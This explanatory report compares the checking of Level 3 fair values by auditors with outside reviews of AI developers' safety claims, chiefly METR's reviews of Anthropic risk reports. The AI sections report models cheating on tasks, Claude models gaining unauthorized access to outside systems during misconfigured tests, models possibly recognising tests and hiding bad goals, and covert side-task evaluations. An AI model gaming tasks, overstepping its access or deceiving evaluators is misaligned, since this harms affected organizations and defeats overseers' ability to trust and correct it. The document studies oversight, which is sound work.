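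Rates fell sharply across the American groups, including small firms that could not have spent close to $1 billion, which suggests a common cause such as a change in how inspectors chose or judged audits. But the PCAOB inspects different small firms each year, and foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse, which is hard to explain if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone. When the figures came out, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working to identify their cause. Until it does, the figures are weak evidence that auditors have become better at checking estimates.

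### Where expertise helps

Hogan and colleagues tested whether expert auditors leave smaller errors in insurers' bond values. They counted an auditor as an expert if it was one of the Big Four, which have national insurance practices and better access to pricing data, or if it had a leading share of the insurance clients in its local market.

They then looked at how these experts dealt with warning signs. Some signs concern a single security, such as the insurer pricing it internally or giving it an unusual fair-value level. Others concern the whole insurer, such as having overvalued its portfolio the year before or biased its reserve for future insurance claims. Both kinds predict overvaluation to some extent. When an insurer gave a security a riskier level than other owners did, the security was 11.5% more likely to be overvalued by more than 5%. When an insurer had biased its claims reserve,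 that likelihood was 4.8% higher.

Clients of both kinds of expert had smaller errors when the warning sign concerned a particular security. When it concerned the insurer as a whole, neither kind of expert detectably reduced errors. Clients of the local specialists had larger errors when the claims reserve was biased, perhaps because the specialists had shifted their effort to the reserve. An auditor can follow up a warning about one bond by checking that bond, but to use a warning about the insurer, the auditor has to connect last year's figures, or a different part of the accounts, with this year's bonds.

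The auditors' work probably accounts for at least part of the improvement. Insurers choose their auditors, so careful insurers may also be more likely to pick experts. But a careful insurer should make smaller errors whichever kind of warning sign is present, and Hogan and colleagues found a difference for only one kind.

Expertise also helps little if the auditor looks only at totals. In its 2011 inspection of KPMG, the PCAOB criticized the firm for investigating differences between a client's values and outside prices only if the difference for the whole portfolio passed a threshold. If one bond is overvalued by $5 million and another is undervalued by the same amount, the total difference is zero and the auditor investigates neither. Someone reviewing an AI model could make the same mistake by looking only at its average score across many dangerous tasks, because a low average can hide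 a high score on the task that matters most.

Experiments that Hogan and colleagues cite suggest that auditors may also need a reason to act on what they notice. Griffith (2018) found that warning signs helped auditors recognize a pattern only when something about the situation, such as a risky client, motivated them to use the information. Kadous and Zhou (2019) found that auditors paid more attention to certain signs when the experimenters reminded them of their intrinsic motivation for the job. Reviewers with valuation skills may therefore miss problems if they treat the work as routine.

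### When outside prices are independent

An auditor can compare the firm's estimate of an asset's value with a price from an outside service. Under AS 2501, the auditor must consider how much experience the service has with that type of asset, what method it uses, and whether the firm's managers can influence it. A broker's quote is better evidence if the broker trades the asset and would have to honor the price.

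Auditors may ask fewer questions about each service's method when several services give similar prices, but only if four conditions hold. The asset or a very similar one must have traded recently, several services must routinely price it, their prices must be reasonably consistent, and they must generally use observable inputs. The loan would fail at least the first and last conditions, so the auditor would have to examine how a service had reached its price. Three services might all value the loan at 10% because they copied the same assumption, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

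Firms can also choose among the services, as the life insurers did when they switched to more generous price sources. Auditors should notice these switches, because they must check whether a firm has changed its data source since the previous year and whether the change is appropriate. According to *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, auditors charged higher fees to insurers that had moved more of their securities to a source that valued them higher, but only where the old value had already been at or above the consensus. This suggests that auditors can tell a suspicious switch from one that corrects a value that was too low.

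Although auditors noticed the switches, insurers that switched upward were still less likely to write a security down, and their write-downs were smaller. The added bias was smaller at insurers with Big Four auditors and at those that employed outside asset managers. A higher fee may pay for extra checking or compensate the auditor for extra risk, but investors still see the higher value in the accounts.

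In an experiment described in the same paper, Salzsieder (2016) found that managers were likely to shop for a favorable valuation when they did not have to tell their board or auditors about it. An auditor who receives a single outside price should therefore ask which other prices the firm obtained.

### When discretion moves elsewhere

Better checking of one assumption can lead a firm to rely on another instead. An insurer that wants to avoid writing down a bond can either report a higher fair value, or accept a low one and say that it intends and is able to keep the bond until the price recovers.

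*Fair Value versus Non-fair Value Discretion and Auditing* (Song, 2025) compared different insurers' treatment of the same securities. Insurers with a Big Four auditor were more likely than others to use non-fair value discretion instead of fair value discretion. The difference was larger where the Big Four had a greater advantage in auditing fair values, which suggests that insurers avoided the kind of discretion their auditor could check best.

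Insurers with Big Four auditors were also more likely to say they would keep the securities and then sell them at a loss. Some of these insurers may have honestly changed their plans, but honest changes should not depend on who audits the insurer. Song mainly compares which option insurers chose, so Big Four auditors may still have reduced total avoidance.

Under AS 2501, auditors can test a stated intention by looking at whether the firm has carried out past plans, what its budgets and minutes record, what reasons it gives, and whether it has the money and legal freedom to follow through. These checks can reveal an implausible plan, but they are less useful when a firm has a plausible plan and no strong commitment to it.

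Similarly, if reviewers began to examine test scores closely, an AI developer could rest more of its case on promises, such as keeping a model for internal use only or responding quickly to misuse. Reviewers would then need to compare the developer's past promises with what it did.

### Which checks suit safety claims

The evidence from audits suggests how much confidence to place in different checks on an AI developer.

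| Type of check | How well auditors do it | Equivalent for a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data and arithmetic | Well, if they have the records | Recalculate scores from the test logs |
| Whether the firm followed its procedure | Well, though good records can hide a bad motive | Confirm which model the developer tested, when and how |
| Consistency between assumptions | Fairly well, especially across many estimates | Compare elicitation effort between models and tests |
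| Ruling out extreme values | Fairly well, if they have independent inputs | Repeat a test with different prompts and tools |
| Choosing a value within a reasonable range | Poorly | Decide whether a risk is "low" or "very low" |
| Testing the firm's stated intentions | Poorly where the plan is plausible | Judge whether the developer will keep a promised safeguard |

The accounting rule that measures a misstatement from the nearest reasonable value would be dangerous for safety claims. Suppose the evidence supports anything from a 1% to a 5% chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. A developer that reported 1% would have made no misstatement under this rule, although the true chance could be 5%. A reviewer should instead publish the whole range, and a regulator should ask whether 5% would be acceptable. The reviewer would not then need to pick the right number within the range,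 which auditors have not been able to do reliably.

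## What have outside reviewers of AI developers been able to establish?

Outside reviewers have found errors in developers' safety claims, corrected overstatements and judged whether the arguments support the conclusions. They have rarely repeated the developers' measurements and have mostly relied on what developers chose to show them. Their access improved greatly during 2026, but the public did not always benefit, because developers could still redact the evidence behind a reviewer's verdict.

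METR, the research organization that examined Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, has the longest public record of outside review. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

### Five reviews of one developer

METR first reviewed Anthropic's claim about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the May review covered automated research. Two more reviews examined Anthropic's August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger from misaligned models, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research again.

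| Review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public material that METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written and spoken answers |
| METR, March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
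| METR, May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe through automated research is very low | Further internal material, and some from an earlier review |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models is low | The internal version of the risk report |
| METR, November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | The private version of the risk report and extensive internal data |

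METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. METR drew heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied, so these agreements are not four independent confirmations. In March and May it also gave weight to the same outside fact, that the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a disaster.

### What METR got to see

The October 2025 review took about two months. Besides the full risk report, Anthropic gave METR a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

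METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer confirms or denies with a short explanation. For example, METR wanted to know whether:

- Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide an ability;
- anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test at any point in training;
- the written reasoning that METR saw was complete and unaltered;
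- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen.

A checklist makes it harder to leave out bad news. A developer can say that a fact it omitted from a report seemed irrelevant, but if it wrongly confirms a checklist item, it has made a specific false statement. The public learns less, because Anthropic's answers remain private and METR could not publish which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

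METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant staff knew of a problem and would mention it, there would be an 80% chance that one randomly chosen interviewee would not reveal it. With ten interviewees, the chance that none would reveal it falls to about 11%.

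In several places METR received a summary or an explanation instead of the raw data. Anthropic gave it estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train Claude Opus 4 compared with earlier models, and explained the method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. In March most of the extra evidence was Anthropic's answers to questions. American audit inspectors have criticized auditors for doing no more than asking managers about their assumptions. METR had less choice than an auditor does, because Anthropic took part voluntarily and could decide what to share.

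### Mistakes that questions brought to light

Reviewers can uncover an error just by asking a question, if the developer investigates before answering. One checklist item concerned training pressure on a model's written reasoning, which can teach the model to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

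METR got this correction without seeing the training data, but it relied on Anthropic to search thoroughly and report honestly. Anthropic later found a similar flaw in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that one correction did not solve the problem.

The March review brought out two smaller problems, both through private correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its models' training environments for anything that would reward seeking power, but it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic check by Anthropic's staff suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest, which largely reassured METR.

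Anthropic also admitted flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. The correction made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. This is sensible, because an error in one test is evidence of how carefully Anthropic checks the rest.

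METR also tested the model itself. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Claude Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and cheating-detection methods for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR concluded that the model might also misbehave in other ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's documents would have had less reason to suspect this.

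### The transcripts that an earlier scan missed

Outside scrutiny can also work before the reviewer reaches any verdict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the open internet accessible.

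Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on July 30, 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They scanned the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access in January 2026.

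Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The second search therefore also relied on Anthropic's own model, but it found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

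METR's only contribution to this discovery was giving Anthropic a reason to gather the files. Preparing records for someone else probably helps because staff have to decide what a complete set would contain, which they may not do for a quick internal search. This is only one case, and Anthropic might eventually have found the transcripts without METR. But it suggests that regulators could benefit from requiring developers to hand over complete records, even if they only have time to read a sample.

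Reviews based on documents can also miss incidents that the developer has not discovered. The fourth incident happened before the March and May reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, but METR could not consider it because Anthropic did not know about it. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

### A true conclusion with a weak argument

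METR rates Anthropic's claims separately for the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agrees. In the March review, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible and considered the information in the report sufficient, but found significant problems with the reasoning.

The most important disagreement concerned Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this. It expected the model to recognize many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's arguments about three of its eight pathways to catastrophe relied on the same assessment, so METR thought those arguments were weaker too.

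METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do by itself. METR still agreed with the overall rating but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

In May, METR went further in the updated version of its review, writing of the section on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The updated review already gave Anthropic credit for corrections that METR expected the company to make.

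METR judged the risk to be very low in both March and May, but in May it judged that Anthropic's report was not enough to show this. Regulators need the judgment about the report more, because a developer whose weak argument is accepted for a safe model may use the same argument for a dangerous one.

### A speedup close to the threshold

METR had much deeper access by the autumn of 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included forecasts of a future model's results.

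The main question was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) summarizes the threshold as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' abilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

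In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

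Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but omitted that the company thought the opposite was plausible. A difference of 0.03 is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimates. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later speedup.

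Considering all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It ruled out that faster growth in computing power explained the increase and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On those estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on how strictly Anthropic reads the second condition.

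METR concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the public version, thought Anthropic had crossed it by then. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

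The reviewers could not settle the question, much as auditors cannot pick the right value within a wide range. They established that the threshold lay well inside the range, which Anthropic's public wording had not made clear. They also learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Regulators could easily ask for such dates, which show how far a company's internal models are ahead of those the public can use.

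Brinsa also describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and two supports METR's earlier doubts about relying on staff to judge what a model can do.

### Who decides what the public learns

METR and Anthropic worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed each text before METR published it. METR considered this reasonable because it had seen sensitive material. The terms varied from one review to the next:

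| Review | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Review the text, on the informal understanding that it would check only for leaks | No changes |
| METR, March 2026 | Redact sensitive details or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
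| METR, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, so readers can't tell from favorable published reviews alone whether it blocked an unfavorable one. In March, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had then not appeared, outsiders would have had reason to ask why.

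A veto could also make reviewers more cautious in what they write. METR said in October 2025 that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of Anthropic's review, and Jurkovic and colleagues said the same of their conclusions a year later. Outsiders can't confirm these statements, but METR's sharp verdict in May makes them more believable.

Reviewers can also check the redactions in a developer's own report. In March METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and found five redactions, four of which Anthropic had attributed to intellectual property. METR noted that one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and judged that none of the five hid much that would help the public understand the risk. Readers still couldn't see the redacted text, but they had some assurance that Anthropic had not removed it to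 hide bad news.

This arrangement came under more strain in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

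Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

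Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors and add to the danger. But the problem is likely to recur as reviewers get deeper access, because the more they see of how a developer builds its models, the more of the evidence the developer will have good reason to keep secret. Like an investor reading an auditor's opinion on a Level 3 asset, a reader of the November assessment learns the conclusion but sees little of the work behind it.

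METR followed a similar procedure in an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide what non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

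METR does not accept payment for any of these assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free use of their models. Confidentiality also depends on the reviewer's own security. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached sensitive information, but developers may cite such incidents when they decide how much to share.

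### How much confidence the reviews can give

A phrase like "METR reviewed the claim" can describe very different amounts of work. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Their review is close to the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, at which an auditor largely trusts the company's statements.

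The November assessment only partly fits the second level. Audits at that level last months, and METR worked for eleven weeks and saw far more internal data. But auditors at that level also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It could establish what Anthropic had measured and how the company interpreted the results, but it could not check the scores by rerunning the tests.

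Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to it and ran its own tests on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The tests gave METR new evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's scores. But METR did not assess the model's alignment or whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's draft summary, although METR approved the final wording.

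Reviewers can check a developer's work or test the claim by other methods, and doing one does not make the other unnecessary. A reviewer who confirms every score may still miss the same problems the developer missed. New tests can avoid this, but a reviewer who runs only those may never learn that the developer left out a bad result. A published review would be easier to interpret if it stated which of the two the reviewer did, for how long, and with what material.

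Anthropic has since offered much closer access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

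Reviewers who work at the company every day can notice things that no one thought to report, and they can choose which records to open. This should make it harder for a developer to mislead them by selecting good results, but it would not guarantee a firm conclusion. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, as does access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be open, so that researchers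 can work out what good standards would be.

METR's experience in November supports Cotra. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR noted that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. More access to Anthropic could not have removed this uncertainty, because Anthropic's own staff shared it. Opening the evidence to more researchers, as Cotra proposes, might help, but it conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for keeping the evidence secret, and publishing some of it carries real dangers.

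### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has often revised its reports in response to METR. An early draft of METR's October 2025 review contained 17 minor and six significant objections, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Some of these were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report in March 2026, METR removed two significant and six minor objections. When METR asked Anthropic to summarize some redacted information about differences between its models, Anthropic added details to the public version.

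These were mostly changes to what Anthropic wrote, and it has been slower to fill the gaps in its evidence. In October 2025 METR recommended new ways to estimate an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Four months later Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, and in March METR again asked for more rigorous tests. METR also raised evaluation awareness as a significant problem in October and March, and Anthropic still listed it as a limitation in August.

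Anthropic did not necessarily ignore the advice. Rewording a paragraph is quick, while nobody yet knows how to build a test that a capable model can't recognize. But a falling number of objections is a poor measure of safety, because a developer can remove an objection by making a more modest claim about the same model.

Some recommendations would have required effort more than new research. In March METR noted that Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered about 10% of its staff's use of Claude Code and recommended raising this to nearly 100%. It also asked Anthropic to state its assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker protections against sabotage. Anthropic had included this assumption in its 2025 report but left it out in 2026, and METR still listed the omission as a significant problem after the March revision.

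The reviews also came too late to influence a decision to start using the model, though such reviews can improve the next report. METR published its verdict on the February report in May, and its November verdict concerned the models Anthropic had in mid-July. If AI is doubling the pace of development, a delay of nearly four months covers about as much progress as eight months did before.

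## Did disclosure rules make Level 3 values more reliable?

Disclosure rules have made Level 3 values easier to understand, but there is little evidence that the rules have made the values more accurate. Analysts and investors seem to have learned something from the new information. But some banks apparently changed what they owned, or how they classified it, to avoid the new disclosures. Insurers' bond values still contained large errors years after the main reforms. Summary tables in company accounts also did less to expose bias than the lists of individual bonds that insurers file with state regulators.

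### What each rule added

SFAS 157 required firms to report how much of each class of assets fell into each level, for financial years beginning after November 15, 2007. For Level 3 it also required a reconciliation, a table showing how gains, purchases, sales and transfers changed the opening balance into the closing balance.

In May 2011 the FASB issued Accounting Standards Update 2011-04, which required firms to disclose numbers for the significant unobservable inputs behind Level 3 values. Firms also had to describe their valuation process and explain in words how changing an input would affect the value. According to Deloitte's *Financial Services Industry Spotlight* (2012), the FASB had first proposed that firms calculate this effect, but dropped the idea after companies objected, although investors supported it. The IASB kept the calculation in IFRS 13 for financial instruments such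 as loans and bonds.

Under ASU 2018-13 (FASB, 2018), listed companies must now give the range and weighted average of each significant unobservable input, or another figure such as the median if it represents the inputs better. They no longer have to describe their valuation process, their policy on when an asset changes level, or transfers between Levels 1 and 2. Readers therefore get more figures on the inputs but less information about how the firm chose them. Weaver's *Fair Value Returns to the Spotlight* reports that one FASB member, Harold Schroeder, planned to dissent because he thought the board had missed a chance to make financial firms give more detail about hard-to-value assets.

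### What a reader learns about the loan

Suppose a fund's only asset is the $100 million loan, which it valued at $62.1 million at the start of the year using a discount rate of 10%. By the end of the year, the payment is four years away and the fund has lowered the rate to 8%. The fund now values the loan at $73.5 million, a gain of $11.4 million. About $6.2 million comes from the payment being a year closer, and $5.2 million comes from the lower rate.

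| Rules | What the accounts show |
|---|---|
| SFAS 157 | The loan is Level 3, the fund valued it by discounting, and its value rose by $11.4 million without a sale |
| ASU 2011-04 | Also that the rate is 8%, that a higher rate would lower the value, and how the fund decides on valuations |
| IFRS 13 | Also how much the value would change at other reasonable rates, such as a fall of $5.2 million at 10% |
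| ASU 2018-13 | The same as ASU 2011-04, but without how the fund decides on valuations |

Under SFAS 157 alone, a reader sees a large gain and can't tell that almost half of it came from a changed assumption. Once the fund has to publish the rate, the reader can compare this year's 8% with last year's 10% and ask for the reason. IFRS 13 saves the reader a calculation they could do only if they knew the payment's date and size. None of the rules helps the reader much in judging whether 8% is the right rate.

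The FASB, as quoted by Deloitte, said it did not intend the disclosures to let readers "replicate the reporting entity's pricing models".

### What firms wrote

Deloitte read the first accounts that 30 American financial companies published under ASU 2011-04, in early 2012. Nearly all the companies either said the new rules had no material effect on their finances or didn't mention an effect. This is unsurprising, because the update mostly changed what firms had to disclose, not how they calculated values.

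Most of the companies gave both a range and a weighted average for their inputs. Some ranges were too wide to be very informative. Two firms owned bonds backed by commercial mortgages and had to assume a loss severity, the share of a loan the lender loses when the borrower defaults. One firm's assumptions ran from 0% to 91% and the other's from 0% to 40%. A reader couldn't tell from the range alone whether 91% applied to one unusual bond or to half the portfolio.

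The written explanations gave little detail. Many companies added a sentence or two on whether raising each input would raise or lower the value. Most acknowledged that some inputs affect each other but did not explain how. Only one of the 30 companies gave all the details about its valuation process that the FASB had suggested.

A larger gap concerned prices from outside suppliers. Of the 24 companies that used them, 16 gave no numbers for the unobservable inputs behind those prices. The rules allow this if the company did not develop the inputs and cannot reasonably obtain them. So readers learned least about prices from suppliers the company had chosen, even though insurers have picked suppliers to get higher values.

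The same weaknesses appeared under the international rules. IASB's *Background–Detailed analysis of feedback received* (2018) summarizes the 67 letters the board received after asking for views on IFRS 13 in 2017. Respondents complained that firms combined very different assets, so that a single line might give yields of 3% to 10%. In some accounts the largest line was labeled "other" without explanation. Most of those who commented on written descriptions of sensitivity found them of little use without numbers. Some investors misread the numbers too, mistaking a range of reasonable values for a stress test, which estimates losses in very bad conditions.

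Investors also told the IASB's staff that they often looked first, and sometimes only, at the fair-value level. This is risky, because Hanley and colleagues found that listed insurers that inflated their own estimates tended to label them Level 2.

Better layout would probably not have solved these problems. *The Information Asymmetry Effects of Expanded Disclosures about Derivative and Hedging Activities* studied SFAS 161, a separate American disclosure rule for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The paper measured bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. These tend to be wider when some investors know more than others. Spreads narrowed more at the companies the rule affected most. More detailed figures and fuller explanations mattered more than putting the information into tables.

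### How analysts and investors responded

Some of the best evidence that the disclosures helped comes from analysts' forecasts. Barron, Chung and Ow Yong (2016), in *The effect of Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 157*, compared firms that owned many Level 3 assets with similar firms that owned none. After SFAS 157, analysts' uncertainty about future earnings fell more for the firms with Level 3 assets. Gains that firms reported on Level 3 assets they had not sold also tended to precede better results, so the gains contained some information.

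Easier forecasting does not show that the values were right, because a steady bias is also predictable. SFAS 157 took effect as the financial crisis began. The crisis should have made firms with Level 3 assets harder to forecast, which strengthens the result, but the recovery may have made them easier to forecast again.

Investors discounted Level 3 assets less in the following years. *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much each dollar of reported assets added to the market value of American banks.

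| Year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Gap between Levels 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 | $0.17 |
| 2009 | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.22 |
| 2010 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 | $0.16 |
| 2011 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 | $0.12 |

By 2011 the difference between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer statistically significant, though the estimated gap of 12 cents on the dollar would matter to a bank if it were real. Goh and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to calmer markets. A January 2010 FASB update may also have helped by expanding the reconciliation. ASU 2011-04 can't have affected these figures directly because, according to Deloitte, it applied only to periods beginning after December 15, 2011.

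In a 2016 thesis, *Level 3 Fair Value Disclosures and Crash Risk*, Sung tested the 2010 and 2011 updates together and found that extreme falls in banks' share prices became less frequent as disclosure increased. The disclosures may have stopped banks from storing up bad news, but bank shares could also have become steadier for other reasons as the crisis receded.

More recent work suggests that the rules did not remove investors' doubts. Jamshidnejad found wider bid-ask spreads on the bonds of companies with more fair-value assets, especially in Levels 2 and 3. That comparison between companies cannot show what the spreads would have been without the disclosures.

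### Firms that disclosed more than they had to

Some firms volunteered information about the controls on their valuations, such as who supplied the prices and who checked them. In *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates*, Chung, Goh and colleagues (2017) found that firms whose assets were harder to value were more likely to do this. Investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets more highly at the firms that did. They seemed to care most about whether prices came from independent outsiders and whether the firm had checked that it assigned assets to the right level.

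In a comparison of matched firms, the disclosures were associated with about 19 cents more market value per dollar of Level 3 assets, about 10 cents more for Level 1 and about 9 cents more for Level 2. Level 1 values are quoted prices, which investors have little reason to doubt even without the disclosures, so some of the difference probably reflects other strengths of the firms that disclosed more.

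Chung and colleagues measured investors' confidence in the values, not the values' accuracy, and assumed that firms really had the controls they described. Investors had some reason to trust outside valuations. Chung and colleagues cite Dietrich and colleagues (2001), who found that external appraisals of property were less biased than directors' own valuations and closer to eventual sale prices. But a firm can get three outside prices, use the highest, and truthfully report only that it used an outside price.

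Extra disclosure did not always reassure investors. In *Voluntary Fair Value Disclosures By Bank Holding Companies*, Weiss and Shon (2015) studied banks during the financial crisis, when the SEC sent letters to chief financial officers about their disclosures. Banks with more Level 3 assets had larger information gaps between investors. Disclosures about asset-backed securities weakened this link, but disclosures about changes in valuation methods strengthened it. Perhaps investors took a change of method as a sign of trouble, which would give firms a reason not to disclose such changes unless a rule required it. The sample was small and the period was unusual.

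### Firms that avoided the disclosures

A disclosure rule can also change which assets firms hold. Iselin and Nicoletti (2017), in *The effects of SFAS 157 disclosures on investment decisions*, compared listed and private banks' holdings of mortgage-backed securities without a guarantee from a US government-backed agency, the type of asset that banks were most likely to value with Level 3 inputs. After SFAS 157, the listed banks changed their portfolios in ways that reduced the share of these securities subject to the disclosures.

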